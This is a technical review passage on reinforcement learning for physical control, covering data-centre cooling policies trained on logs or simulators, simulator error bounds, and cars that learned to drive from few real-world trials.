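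The researchers observed no thermal safety violations during the experiments. This is encouraging but does not show that violations are very rare. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every four weeks. The policy also controlled only some of the units for part of that time, and PID controllers on the others could have compensated for its mistakes.

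The saving also applies to a small part of the cooling system. Cooling typically uses 30 to 40% of a large data centre's energy, according to Zhan and colleagues, but most of that goes to equipment outside the server rooms. The cooling units in the two rooms used about 4 to 6% as much energy as the servers, so cutting their use by a fifth saves energy equal to about 1% of what the servers use. The steady pumps and water temperature suggest that the policy did not simply shift the work to the chillers, but the published results do not include the chillers' energy use.

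### A test room where mistakes were affordable

Comparing several unproven algorithms in the data centre was too risky, so Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They collected about 43,000 samples there over 61 days. They deliberately varied the server loads and control settings more than a commercial data centre would, so every method could learn from a wider range of conditions.

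Each method controlled the unit for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. CQL and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm called CCA saved energy by letting the cold aisle overheat. The new method never exceeded the limit and was more efficient than the other methods that kept the room cool, including PID and the model-predictive controller from Google's server floor.

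CQL overheated the room even though it is designed to be conservative. Its conservatism applies to the total reward, which combines energy and temperature, so a policy can earn a reliably high total if it saves a lot of energy while letting the room overheat somewhat. Staying near the logged actions doesn't guarantee safety either, particularly if the logs include periods above the new limit.

The researchers also trained their method without the symmetry condition. The version with the condition was much more efficient at both low and high server loads. This is the most direct evidence that the condition improves control as well as prediction. However, each run lasted only six hours, and the policy adjusted one temperature setpoint instead of 22 fans and valves. The test therefore does not show how much the condition contributed in the commercial server rooms.

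### How much data and how good

To study what makes a log useful, Wang and colleagues trained an expert controller in their simulated buildings, added random changes to some of its actions and gave the resulting logs to CQL. In the simulated data centre, CQL did best when 10 or 20% of the actions had moderate random changes. In the mixed-use building, the best share was between 30 and 50%. Mildly imperfect logs contain more alternatives to compare than logs from a nearly perfect controller, and the learner can combine good decisions from different days.

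Cutting the simulated logs from a million samples to 100,000 barely affected the results. At the simulated data centre's six decisions an hour, 100,000 samples take a little under two years to collect, about as long as Room A's log. However, the random changes in these simulations did not depend on the state of the building, so they showed the effects of actions in a way that ordinary PID logs do not. A log of 100,000 samples from a real plant in steady operation could still contain too little information.

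Wang and colleagues also found that controllers work better when given recent observations as well as current ones. Walls and furniture store heat that no sensor measures directly, but past temperatures give clues about it. In the mixed-use building, controllers given only the current measurements used more power than the existing rules and broke the temperature limits more often. Controllers given the last 20 observations used 12% less power than the rules in a test location, and violations fell from 35% to 28% of the time. These controllers were trained in the simulator, but CQL achieved similar results when trained on their logs.

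The researchers tested CQL's policy in the simulator after every stage of training and reported the best version, which would not be possible on a real plant. An operator with only logs would have to choose a version by off-policy evaluation and might choose a worse one.

### Offline learning in other buildings

Few buildings have been controlled by a policy trained on logs. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is close to controlling a hotel's chilled-water valves this way. Its first version learned in a simulator that looked up similar moments in the building's records. For some units, the simulator had learned that hot rooms and open valves occur together, because the existing controller opens the valves when rooms are hot, but not that opening a valve cools the room.

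The second version learns directly from the records every night. In a replay of 60 days of data, a version without special safeguards drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing controller's valve positions. Ali and colleagues therefore added a penalty, similar to the one in TD3+BC, that keeps each new policy near the one already in use. They also tied the value estimates to observed returns.

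As of November 2026, the hotel system had run only in *shadow mode*, in which it records recommendations but does not carry them out. It gains new data every night, but all of the data come from the existing controller, so they don't show the results of following the system's recommendations. Ali and colleagues treat fitted Q evaluation as a rough guide to whether a policy is improving, and they conclude that only a trial in which the policy is in control can show whether it beats the existing system. They estimate that such a trial would take about four weeks to measure a 10% saving, with an uncertainty of half its size at 68% confidence. A 5% saving would take about four months.

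The Tsinghua University researchers behind the Chinese experiment are now building a company to apply their work in industry. Other groups still train in simulation despite the difficulty of building an accurate model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in a digital twin of a house and then ran it in the occupied building without further learning. The controller kept the rooms within their comfort limits for part of a heating season, though they describe real-world applications of such controllers as still "extremely limited".

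## Building a simulator of the cooling plant instead

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that was trained in a simulator to control airflow and then ran in working data centres from 2021. It supports the main argument against learning on the plant itself, which is that if engineers can model how heat, air and water move through a plant, they can train a policy without experimenting on live servers. They can also train it on heat waves and failures that are missing from the logs. On this view, engineers could have built a simulator instead of relying on the Chinese data centre's 20 months of logs. The argument depends on whether a simulator correctly predicts the effects of actions that have rarely or never been tried on the plant.

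### Meta's simulator-trained controller

Most of Meta's existing data centres cool their servers with outside air. Fans push the air through filters and a misting chamber, where evaporating water can cool or humidify it, and then down into the server hall. The permitted range of temperature and humidity is fixed, so the policy adjusts the airflow. Moving less air uses less fan power and, in hot or dry weather, less water.

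The simulator is a physical model of the building. Engineers supply the geometry, construction materials, equipment efficiencies and control rules. Differential equations then turn the weather, server load and setpoints into temperatures, pressures and energy use. Meta (2022) had explained that a single miscalculation on a live data centre could cause problems such as a loss of power, so it tests control policies in the simulator first. Training goes as follows:

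1. The program starts from a state recorded in a real data centre.
2. It tries different airflow setpoints in the simulator, which predicts the next state and the reward for each.
3. It keeps the pairs of state and action with the best rewards.
4. It trains the policy on those pairs and repeats the cycle.

In the pilot region, the policy set the airflow directly. Over a couple of years, the supply fans used 20% less energy on average and water use fell by 4%, while temperatures stayed within the permitted range. According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres and no longer considers it an experiment. Most of its newest data centres for AI use liquid cooling.

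Meta does not explain how it measured the 20%. It compares the policy's airflow with the old control system's setpoint and notes that airflow savings convert easily to fan energy savings, so the figure may be partly a calculation. Because fan power rises with the cube of speed, about 7% less airflow would be enough to save 20%. The years of live control are stronger evidence than the percentage, since they show that a policy trained without exploring on the plant can keep real servers within their limits.

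### Physics, logs or both

Meta's simulator is *physics-based*. Such a model has few parameters to fit, and it can make predictions for settings the plant has never used, because conservation of energy still holds at those settings. But it includes only the effects that someone wrote into it. For example, the controller in the Trane buildings learned to compensate for a chiller sensor that gave wrong readings, an error that a physical model would normally have left out.

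A *learned* simulator is a statistical model, often a neural network, trained on logged data to predict the next state. It can learn faults like this one from the logs, but it can't learn how the plant behaves in conditions the logs don't cover.

A *hybrid* simulator fixes the relations that engineers trust and learns the rest from data. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient GPU Data-Center Cooling* (Chien, 2026), a student project at Stanford, built one from the logs of Marconi100, an Italian supercomputer. Five neural networks predict how temperatures, flows and power change every ten seconds. At first the model predicted power usage effectiveness without constraints, and its typical error was 7.4, although the true value is about 1.5. Chien then required chiller power to equal the computers' power multiplied by a learned factor between 0.02 and 0.60, which almost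 eliminated the error.

### Two simulators for training

Researchers have had public simulators for this purpose since at least 2018, when *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris et al., 2018) connected the building simulator EnergyPlus to standard learning software. The IBM team trained a policy to set the air temperature and airflow for each of two server rooms in an example data centre. The policy reduced average power by 22% compared with the controller built into EnergyPlus. Its reward levelled off after about 200,000 steps, which could take up to 5.7 years on a real plant at 15 minutes a step.

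The IBM experiment also shows the value of varied simulated weather. One policy trained for 300 simulated years on San Francisco's weather alone. In tests with weather from five US locations, it kept only 88.2% of temperatures between 22 and 25 °C. A policy trained on weather from San Francisco, Colorado and Florida kept 99.6% in that range, and it also did well in Chicago and Washington, which were not in its training data. A real plant in San Francisco could not have provided this variety. Moriyama and colleagues planned to control a real IBM data centre next, but their published results are all simulated.

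*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) provides a more detailed simulator, which extends a physics-based model of the liquid cooling at Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Learned policies can set the water temperature at the cooling towers, the temperature and flow of coolant in each cabinet, and the valves that divide the coolant among groups of servers.

In a small configuration with two towers and five cabinets, the best policy kept server temperatures between 20 and 40 °C 95.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a set of rules. The towers also used 13% less power. The rules were a weak baseline, since they let temperatures leave that range almost a quarter of the time. The researchers had adapted them from an industry guideline not written for data centres. Training the cabinet policy took 2 million steps, equivalent to 19 years of operation at one step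 every five minutes.

The advantage also varied with the size of the simulated plant. With 25 cabinets, the policy used 20% less tower power than the rules. With 15, it used 2% more but kept temperatures in range more often. Naug and colleagues have not yet run a policy on the real machine. They propose testing it first on a small physical cooling system, then in shadow mode at a data centre, and finally in control of a limited, non-critical part of the plant.

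### A digital twin of Frontier's cooling

Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, modelled the same supercomputer but used no reinforcement learning. Their digital twin covers the water that carries heat from the servers' coolant towards the cooling towers. This water flows through three active branches. In branch *i*, it returns at a temperature of

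$$T_{\text{ret},i} = T_{\text{sup}} + \frac{Q_i}{f_i\,\dot m\,c_p}$$

where $T_{\text{sup}}$ is the supply temperature, $Q_i$ is the heat from the computers, $\dot m$ is the total flow and $f_i$ is the branch's share of it. The constant $c_p$ is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of fluid by one degree. In the twin, pump power rises with the cube of the flow. The tower fans use less power when the supply water can be warmer.

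The researchers had 47,186 usable records from 2023, taken ten minutes apart. They fitted one main parameter, the proportion of glycol antifreeze in the coolant, which determines $c_p$. They also scaled the pump equation to match measured power at one operating point. To check the twin, they gave it the recorded supply temperatures, flows and heat loads and compared its return temperatures with the measured ones. The typical error was 0.6 to 0.9 °C, or 2.0 to 2.7% of the average temperature.

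This check is easier to pass than it looks, because nobody measured the heat loads independently. The data set calculates them from the measured flow and temperature rise, with $c_p$ = 3,709 joules per kilogram per degree. The twin reverses that calculation with $c_p$ = 3,500, so

$$\text{predicted rise} = \frac{3{,}709}{3{,}500}\times\text{measured rise} \approx 1.06\times\text{measured rise}$$

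Jadhav and Liu chose a different constant to avoid this circularity, but the error now mostly reflects the 6% difference between the two constants. In the busiest branch, the water warms by 13.8 °C on average, and 6% of that is 0.8 °C, close to the reported error of 0.9 °C. The check also leaves out the pumps and tower fans, whose energy use the study is meant to reduce.

For each record, a standard gradient-based optimiser searches for the flow and supply temperature that minimise predicted power while keeping the return water below 42 °C. Adjusting only the flow saves 20.4% of the year's pump and fan energy. Adjusting both saves 30.1%, or 27.8% with limits on how quickly they can change. Each saving is the difference between two model calculations. Nobody has run the plant with the optimised settings, though the researchers plan a pilot on some of its branches.

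An error that affects both calculations equally cancels out, as Jadhav and Liu point out, but an error in the effect of an action does not. For example, if pump power rises with the square of the flow instead of the cube, the saving from adjusting flow alone falls from 20.4% to 10.9%, and the 27.8% figure falls to 21.3%.

Jadhav and Liu's *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes a model that the same researchers built from Frontier's logs. It predicts the power used by the cooling and other supporting equipment, and is constrained so that more heat or more flow never lowers the prediction. Small changes to temperature and flow appeared to save 127 MWh a year, but only 13.4 MWh remained after the researchers removed changes that were outside the logged range, too small to distinguish from error or too frequent. The physics-based twin implies a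 saving of 505 MWh. Part of the difference comes from the limits on flow rather than from model error, since the twin could cut the average flow by about a quarter, while the log-based study never allowed a cut of more than 10%.

Even the 127 MWh may be mostly noise. The study calculates a saving by subtracting the predicted power after a change from the measured power, and it counts negative results as zero, so whenever measured power happens to be above the prediction, the difference looks like a saving. With the settings unchanged, the same method finds 85 MWh of apparent waste. The model's average error is about 0.021 MW, and roughly half of that remains when negative results count as zero. Over the 8,300 hours of data, that half adds up to 86 MWh, so prediction errors alone would produce about the same result at a plant that wasted nothing.

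### How a small error grows

A simulator that is nearly right at each step can still give a poor estimate of long-term reward. Let $V$ be the true value of a state under some policy and $\hat V$ its value in the simulator. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator gets them right, but that its probabilities for the next state are off by ε, adding up the absolute differences over all states. With $P$ and $\hat P$ for the true and simulated probabilities, the error in the value is

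$$V - \hat V = \gamma\,(P-\hat P)\,V + \gamma\,\hat P\,(V-\hat V)$$

The first term is the new error from one step. A total difference of ε means that the simulator assigns at most ε/2 of the probability to the wrong states. Values run from 0 to 1/(1 − γ), so this misplaced probability can change the result by at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). The second term is the error carried over from later steps. If Δ is the largest error in any state, then

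$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Kearns and Singh first proved this result, the *simulation lemma*, in 2002. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the error bound is about 50 on a scale of 100, so a 1% error per step could make the simulator's long-term estimates almost useless.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the lemma exaggerates because it counts some of the misplaced probability more than once. After *t* steps, the true and simulated probabilities still overlap by at least (1 − ε/2)^t. This leads to an exact worst case:

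$$\Delta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

For the same numbers, it is about 33. The loss from using the simulator's best policy on the real system is at most twice as large, because the simulator may underestimate how well the real system's best policy performs and overestimate the chosen one.

An error of 33 requires an extreme system. In Lobel and Parr's example, the real system stays in a good state and earns 1 at every step, while the simulated one has a 0.5% chance per step of permanently entering a state that earns nothing. At five-minute steps, this would be like predicting that a plant that never fails will break down permanently after about 17 hours on average. In most cooling plants, an error of half a degree tends to fade, because heat flows in proportion to temperature differences. It grows only where the system is unstable, as in Recht's toy data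 centre.

A shorter horizon leaves less time for errors to build up. The table gives the bounds for ε = 0.01 as a percentage of the largest possible value:

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 49.5% | 33.1% |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| 0.80 | 5 steps | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Naug and colleagues used 0.95 for the cooling towers and 0.80 for the cabinets. Meta's method, as described, compares actions by the reward of a single simulated step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that some methods predict fewer than ten steps ahead because of the quadratic growth in the lemma. But a short horizon hides slow effects, as in the Trane buildings.

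Frequent replanning, as on Google's server floor, helps in a similar way because each new measurement replaces a prediction. In Chien's hybrid model, the typical error rose from 0.033 after one step to 0.108 after five and 0.291 after 30, in units of each variable's normal variation. A controller that plans five steps ahead and then measures again avoids most of this growth. But replanning corrects only the starting state, so if the model gets the effect of the pumps wrong, every new plan contains the same mistake.

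### Making learned models cautious

Policies trained in a learned simulator tend to exploit its overestimates, as Q-learning does with logged data. One remedy, as in the Trane buildings, is to penalise actions on which an ensemble of networks disagrees. Chien's project does this with a method called MOPO, which replaces the predicted reward *r* with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\sigma(s,a)$$

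where σ is the spread of the networks' predictions and λ sets the degree of caution. Suppose that slowing the pumps slightly would save 10 kW with a spread of 1, and slowing them by half would save 40 kW with a spread of 20. With λ = 1, the scores are 9 and 20, so the larger change wins. With λ = 2 they are 8 and 0, and the smaller change wins.

Chien also limits each simulated run to five steps and starts it from a recorded state, so the run stays fairly close to the data. A stricter method stops a run as soon as the networks disagree by more than a set amount and gives the policy a large negative reward. The policy then learns to avoid conditions that the model cannot predict.

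These methods work only if the networks' predictions differ where they are wrong. Networks trained on the same logs can make the same error. If the pumps always ran at full speed in those logs, all five networks might predict that pump speed has no effect on temperature, and their matching predictions would make a dangerous action look safe. Luo and colleagues needed separate tests of cause and effect in the Trane buildings for this reason.

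Chien's results show how hard it is to judge a policy inside a learned model. A planner that searched for good actions in the model reduced simulated cooling energy by 8.15%, while conservative Q-learning, which stays close to the logged actions, saved only 0.3%. The planner ran the pumps at 51 to 67% of full speed, although they had run at close to 100% throughout the logs. Chien concludes that the model is accurate enough because its total reward nearly matches the real data's (−7.94 against −7.98), but this comparison used only the old controller's actions. The planner's larger saving could come from better settings or from errors in the model, and a test in the same model cannot show which.

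### Is an accurate simulator really missing?

Zhan and colleagues argue that accurate simulators of server rooms are expensive to build and that the gap between simulation and reality remains large. Jadhav and Liu argue that physics-based digital twins perform well in conditions outside the range of past operation, and that a twin with one fitted parameter is good enough for optimising setpoints. Building such models is also becoming cheaper. Ullah and colleagues cite a method that automatically calibrates models of server halls so that their predicted temperatures match sensor readings to within a degree.

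Part of the disagreement comes from what each controller adjusts. Meta's policy sets the total airflow, and the Frontier twin sets one flow and one temperature. Conservation of energy largely determines the effects of these settings. Zhan and colleagues' policy sets the fans and valves of up to 11 cooling units, whose effects depend on how air moves between particular racks. The claim that cooling plants have no accurate simulator is therefore too broad. Meta's live results suggest that an adequate one exists for the airflow of a whole building, but they provide little evidence about controlling individual units.

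Close agreement with past data does not settle the matter either. In Darmstadt, the simulator matched the plant's real consumption closely, but the policy's advantage disappeared on the real network. What a controller needs is an accurate prediction of how energy and temperature will change when it does something new. Engineers could test a particular plant's simulator as follows:

1. Train a policy in the simulator and list the settings it would use that are rare or absent in the logs.
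2. Try some of those settings on the plant, within safe limits and at times chosen at random in advance.
3. Compare the measured changes in energy and temperature with the predicted changes.
4. If they agree, alternate the policy with the old controller from day to day and compare the measured saving with the predicted one.

The simulator is accurate enough if its errors in step 3 are small compared with the possible saving and leave a margin below the temperature limits. At Frontier, testing the pumps would be quick, because a few power meter readings could show whether their power follows the cube law or rises with the square of the flow. With the flow at 80% of its usual rate, the pumps should use 51% of their usual power in the first case and 64% in the second. Testing the tower fans would take longer, because their power also depends on the weather.

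Plants change, so one test is not enough. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when operators update a simulator only with data from the policy in use. In its example, a shop that sells out of a product can't tell from its sales whether customers would have bought more. Similarly, a plant that always runs its pumps slowly produces no data on whether running them faster has become worthwhile. If such an unseen change continues steadily, the total loss can grow with the square of time.

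Parikh and colleagues propose trying other actions at random on a sample of units for a fixed period, while limiting the expected loss. In their simulation of vending machines, these experiments did best in most cases where mistakes caused large losses and demand had shifted at many machines. Where the losses were small, no strategy beat the original simulator's policy by more than a few per cent. Operators of a server hall with 50 air-handling units could run such an experiment on a few of them, but operators of a plant with a single set of chillers would have to run it during certain hours instead.

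These experiments weaken the main reason to use a simulator, which is to avoid trials on the plant. A simulator would have saved little exploration time on Google's server floor, where exploration took only three hours. It is more useful for conditions that are rare or would be dangerous to create, such as a heat wave or a failed chiller, and for new buildings that have no logs. Meta gives both as reasons for its approach.

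## A car that learned to follow a lane in minutes

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues at Wayve, 2018) describes a small electric car that learned to follow a lane after 15 minutes of practice on a real road. The car started without logs of earlier driving or a policy trained in a simulator. However, the researchers had used a simulator beforehand to choose the learning algorithm's settings, and the 15 minutes do not include that work.

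### The car, the road and the reward

The car was a Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seater, and it was trained on 250 metres of private road. Its policy received the image from one roof camera, the current speed and the steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a target speed. A conventional controller adjusted the throttle to reach that speed. A safety driver sat in the car, ready to take over when the policy made a mistake.

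Each episode began in the middle of the lane and ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The reward at each step was the forward speed, so the total for an episode was the distance driven. This reward needs no map or examples of correct steering. Earlier work in simulation had rewarded a car for staying near the centre of the lane, but on a real road that requires a separate program to find the lane, and its mistakes would carry over into the policy.

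### An actor and a critic

Q-learning has to find the action with the highest value. That is easy with ten fan speeds, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. Kendall and colleagues used *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), which avoids the search by training two networks. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) gives a short summary of the method. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* is a value function that learns to predict

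$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

where *d* is 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise. The critic therefore needs only the value of the action that the actor would choose next. To improve the actor, the program calculates how the critic's prediction would change if the steering angle changed slightly, then adjusts the actor in the direction that raises it. If the critic predicts 6.0 for driving straight on and 6.2 for steering slightly left, the actor learns to steer a little further left in that state.

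The discount factor was 0.9, which gives an effective horizon of only ten steps. If the car moves at a constant speed *v*, its value *n* steps before a takeover is

$$Q = v\,\frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{1-0.9}$$

The value is 1.0*v* one step before the takeover, 6.5*v* ten steps before and 9.6*v* thirty steps before, and it never exceeds 10*v*. The policy apparently ran ten times a second, so a takeover more than three seconds away hardly affected the value. The car therefore learned to avoid takeovers in the next few seconds rather than to maximise the whole distance to the next one. At 10 km/h it covers about 8 metres in three seconds, which is enough warning to follow a lane.

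DDPG stores its samples in a *replay buffer* and trains on them repeatedly. Kendall and colleagues had the program choose samples in proportion to the critic's error on them, so a sample with an error of 2 was chosen 20 times as often as one with an error of 0.1. After an episode, the program made 250 updates with 64 samples each, for a total of 16,000 selections. The best run covered 195.5 metres in total, which takes 70 seconds at 10 km/h and produces about 700 samples. Even if slower driving tripled that number, each round of updates would use every sample about eight times on average.

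### Exploration with a person in the car

To explore, the program added noise to the actor's choices. Like the random walks on Google's server floor, the noise *x* carried over from one step to the next, though only partly:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta\,(\mu - x_t) + \sigma\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here ε is a fresh random number, σ is the size of the random changes, and θ controls how quickly the noise returns to its average μ. The best values in the simulator were θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4. With θ = 0.6, each step keeps 40% of the noise's previous deviation from μ. With θ = 0.1, each step would keep 90%, and the car would pull to one side for much longer.

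Larger, longer-lasting deviations expose the learner to more of the road but are harder for the safety driver to anticipate. Kendall and colleagues describe a direct trade-off between useful noise and the driver's comfort. On the real road, they adjusted the noise until the car behaved roughly as it had in the simulator.

### Train, test, undo and done

The safety driver controlled the experiment with four commands:

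- *Train* runs the policy with noise and updates the networks afterwards. In the earliest episodes the program skipped the updates and only collected data.
- *Test* runs the policy without noise or learning, to measure how well it drives.
- *Undo* deletes the last episode and restores the networks to their earlier state. The driver used it when an episode ended for a reason unrelated to the policy, most often because another driver wanted to use the road.
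- *Done* ends the experiment, which the researchers did once the test reward stopped rising.

Without the undo command, the critic would have learned that the car's position was dangerous when the driver had actually taken over because of an approaching vehicle. The updates took about 25 seconds and ran while the driver spent about 10 seconds steering back to the middle of the lane, so computing delayed the next episode more than the human reset did.

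### The results

Kendall and colleagues compared two learned policies with random steering and with driving straight ahead at constant speed:

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per takeover in test | Takeovers in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | – | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead | – | – | – | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
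| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | – | 0 |

Driving straight ahead led to 11 takeovers, so the road required steering. The policy trained on raw images probably drove 143 metres before its single takeover, since one takeover over the full 250 metres would give a figure of 250 metres per takeover. The policy trained on compressed images completed the road after training on only 195.5 metres of driving, so at least 54 metres of its test were on road where it had never trained.

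Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007), in *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*, had already taught a real car to steer in less than 20 minutes, using a neural value function and no simulator. Their method, from Riedmiller's *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, also stored and reused samples. As Kendall and colleagues point out, that car followed a GPS path in an area without obstacles, and its reward depended on its distance from the path. The Twizy took about as long to learn, but it had to find the road in a camera image and had no measure of its distance from the correct line.

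### Learning to see before learning to steer

The compressed images came from a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learns without any reward. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the image from that list. Kendall and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the car during five episodes of random driving. The actor and critic used the list instead of the pixels. *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, by Lange and Riedmiller, had already applied autoencoders to control from images in 2010.

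Compressing the images with an autoencoder can reduce the number of trials needed. The autoencoder learns how roads and verges vary using only the images, so the car needs the scarce driver takeovers only to learn steering.

Compression reduced the number of episodes by 69%, but the distance driven by only 35%, because the average episode was twice as long. If speeds were similar, the number of samples also fell by about a third. Compression had made little difference in the simulator. Kendall and colleagues attribute its benefit on the real road to the greater visual complexity there. This is plausible, but they report only one run for each method.

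### Trials that the 15 minutes leave out

The simulator generated random country roads with different textures, markings and weather. Kendall and colleagues used it to choose the learning rates, the number of updates after each episode, the discount factor, the noise and when to end an episode. They found, for instance, that ending episodes before the car had strayed far produced a better policy. They don't report how many simulated runs this tuning took.

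*Sample-Efficient Automated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that researchers should count samples from the moment they begin work on a new task, including those used for every setting they try. Three values for each of five settings make 243 combinations, and testing them all on the car at 15 minutes each would take about 61 hours. Searches in simulation can be much larger. For *The Open Ant* (2026), a walking robot for research, researchers trained 6,912 policies in simulation and picked 11 to run on the physical machine.

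Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* that the choice of settings can also significantly change both a method's final performance and the number of samples it needs. The best settings can depend on the random numbers used during tuning, so a setting that looks good in one run may have done well only by chance.

Simulated trials are much easier to run than real ones, so one can argue that they should not count toward the data needed. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) allows this for applications whose settings carry over from a simulator to the real system. Kendall and colleagues chose their settings in a simulator they describe as simple, and those settings carried over to the car. A simulator can apparently be good enough for choosing settings even if nobody would trust a policy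 trained in it.

Systems without a simulator do not have this option. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) counts trying many settings in parallel among the techniques that work only in a simulator. On a real system, the rewards earned during learning matter, so every bad setting tried means lost reward.

Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tried to choose settings from logs instead. Using sensor data from a water treatment plant in Alberta, they built a model that predicts what happens next by looking up similar recorded moments. With a week of data, the model generally ranked the learning rates in the right order, while predictions from two neural networks broke down after 50 to 100 steps. But the learner only predicted sensor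 readings and took no actions. Choosing settings for a controller would also require the model to predict the effects of actions, which often can't be learned from logs.

The published table also gives only the best performance of each method, without the number of attempts. Suppose a method learns the road within 11 episodes in one run out of five. The best of ten runs would then succeed 89% of the time, even though a typical run fails. A researcher can keep the best policy, but a plant owner who can make only one attempt needs to know how a typical run turns out.

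Finally, the road was short, slow and almost empty. Experiments with small race cars give some evidence of how well such quick learning carries over to another road. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) trained three policies on one track and tested them on another. One beat the conventional controller there after a single collision, but the other two left the track so often that the researchers stopped the test. After training on the new track for one more battery charge, all three drove it well.

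### Fewer takeovers, fewer lessons

Although the Twizy received a reward at every step, most of those rewards contained little information about steering. At a steady speed, good and bad steering earn the same amount until the driver takes over. The takeovers are therefore the main source of information about mistakes, and they become rarer as the policy improves:

| Distance between takeovers | Takeovers per kilometre | Driving time for 100 takeovers at 30 km/h |
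|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 100 | 2 minutes |
| 143 m | 7 | 29 minutes |
| 10 km | 0.1 | 33 hours |
| 10,000 km | 0.0001 | 3.8 years |

The 250-metre road was ideal for this reward because a beginner fails there every few metres. Kendall and colleagues call the reward "incredibly sparse" and expect that surpassing human drivers will require a better one.

Wayve was more optimistic in a blog post that New Atlas quoted in 2018, imagining a fleet that started at 95% of human driving quality and improved from takeovers over a full day of driving. A larger fleet would collect takeovers faster, but a hundred cars that each drove 240 km a day would cover 24,000 km and, at one takeover per 10,000 km, produce only two or three takeovers a day. Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes a system that learned from 30 hours of human driving instead, and by then the company listed takeovers as one learning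 signal among several.

A denser reward can provide information between failures, but designing one requires more knowledge of the task. For example, a reward for staying near the centre of the lane scores the steering at every step.

### What FastRLAP took from earlier data

*FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues, 2023) combined such a reward with data from other robots. Its one-tenth-scale car learned to drive fast around courses up to 120 metres long. At each step, the car's reward was its speed towards the next checkpoint, minus penalties for collisions and getting stuck. Driving at 3 m/s directly towards the checkpoint gave a reward of 3, and driving at the same speed 60 degrees off course gave 1.5.

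Before practice began, the researchers used implicit Q-learning to train an image encoder on recordings of a different robot that people had driven slowly outdoors. This taught the encoder to pick out features relevant to navigation, and the researchers then kept it fixed. On each new course, a person first drove one slow lap, which supplied half the samples in every update during practice.

The car then practised by itself. When it crashed or got stuck, a simple program reversed it a short distance at a random steering angle. Practice usually took less than 20 minutes, or about 12,000 samples at ten a second. On some courses, the car needed 30 to 40 minutes to approach a human expert's lap times. New courses needed no change to the settings.

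To find out where the saving came from, the researchers removed parts of the system on a small indoor course with tight turns:

| Version | Time until first lap completed | Best lap | Median of last five laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 117 s | 10.9 s | 11.7 s |
| No earlier training of the encoder | 233 s | 12.7 s | 20.0 s |
| Encoder trained to classify photographs | 50 s | 19.7 s | 21.1 s |
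| No slow lap | 239 s | 16.0 s | 62.6 s |

Data from the other robot halved the time to the first lap, cutting about two minutes, and made later laps faster. In a simulated race, the data again halved the time to the first lap, but the car trained without it eventually drove just as fast. The slow lap saved at least as much time as the other robot's data in both tests, although it lasted only 17 seconds on the indoor course. The car learned from that lap how to get all the way round, so it practised on the whole course from the start.

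Earlier data could not replace practice, as a policy trained only on 15 minutes of expert driving never completed a lap. It is unclear how much the encoder helped, because the version without earlier training used a different algorithm. A fixed encoder also makes training faster to compute, since the program does not have to retrain it after every batch of images. Some of the saving may therefore be in computing time rather than in samples.

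An existing controller can save even more training time than old data. Hildisch and colleagues' race car learned only small corrections to a conventional controller, and it beat the best conventional lap time within one battery charge of 20 to 33 minutes. Without that controller, learning to drive the same track to a similar standard took 82 minutes.

### Crashes that do not end the drive

These experiments depended on a car that could withstand collisions. The full FastRLAP system crashed 126 times in its run on the small indoor course. Stachowicz and colleagues warn that a larger vehicle could seriously damage itself and would need explicit safety measures.

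Frequent crashes also raise a question about the value function. In the formula for the Twizy's critic, everything after a takeover is worth zero, although the car soon drives on. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, call this a hidden penalty, because it makes crashes cost more than the reward specifies. They treat the crash and the recovery as one long step of *L* time steps:

$$y = r + \gamma^{L}\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

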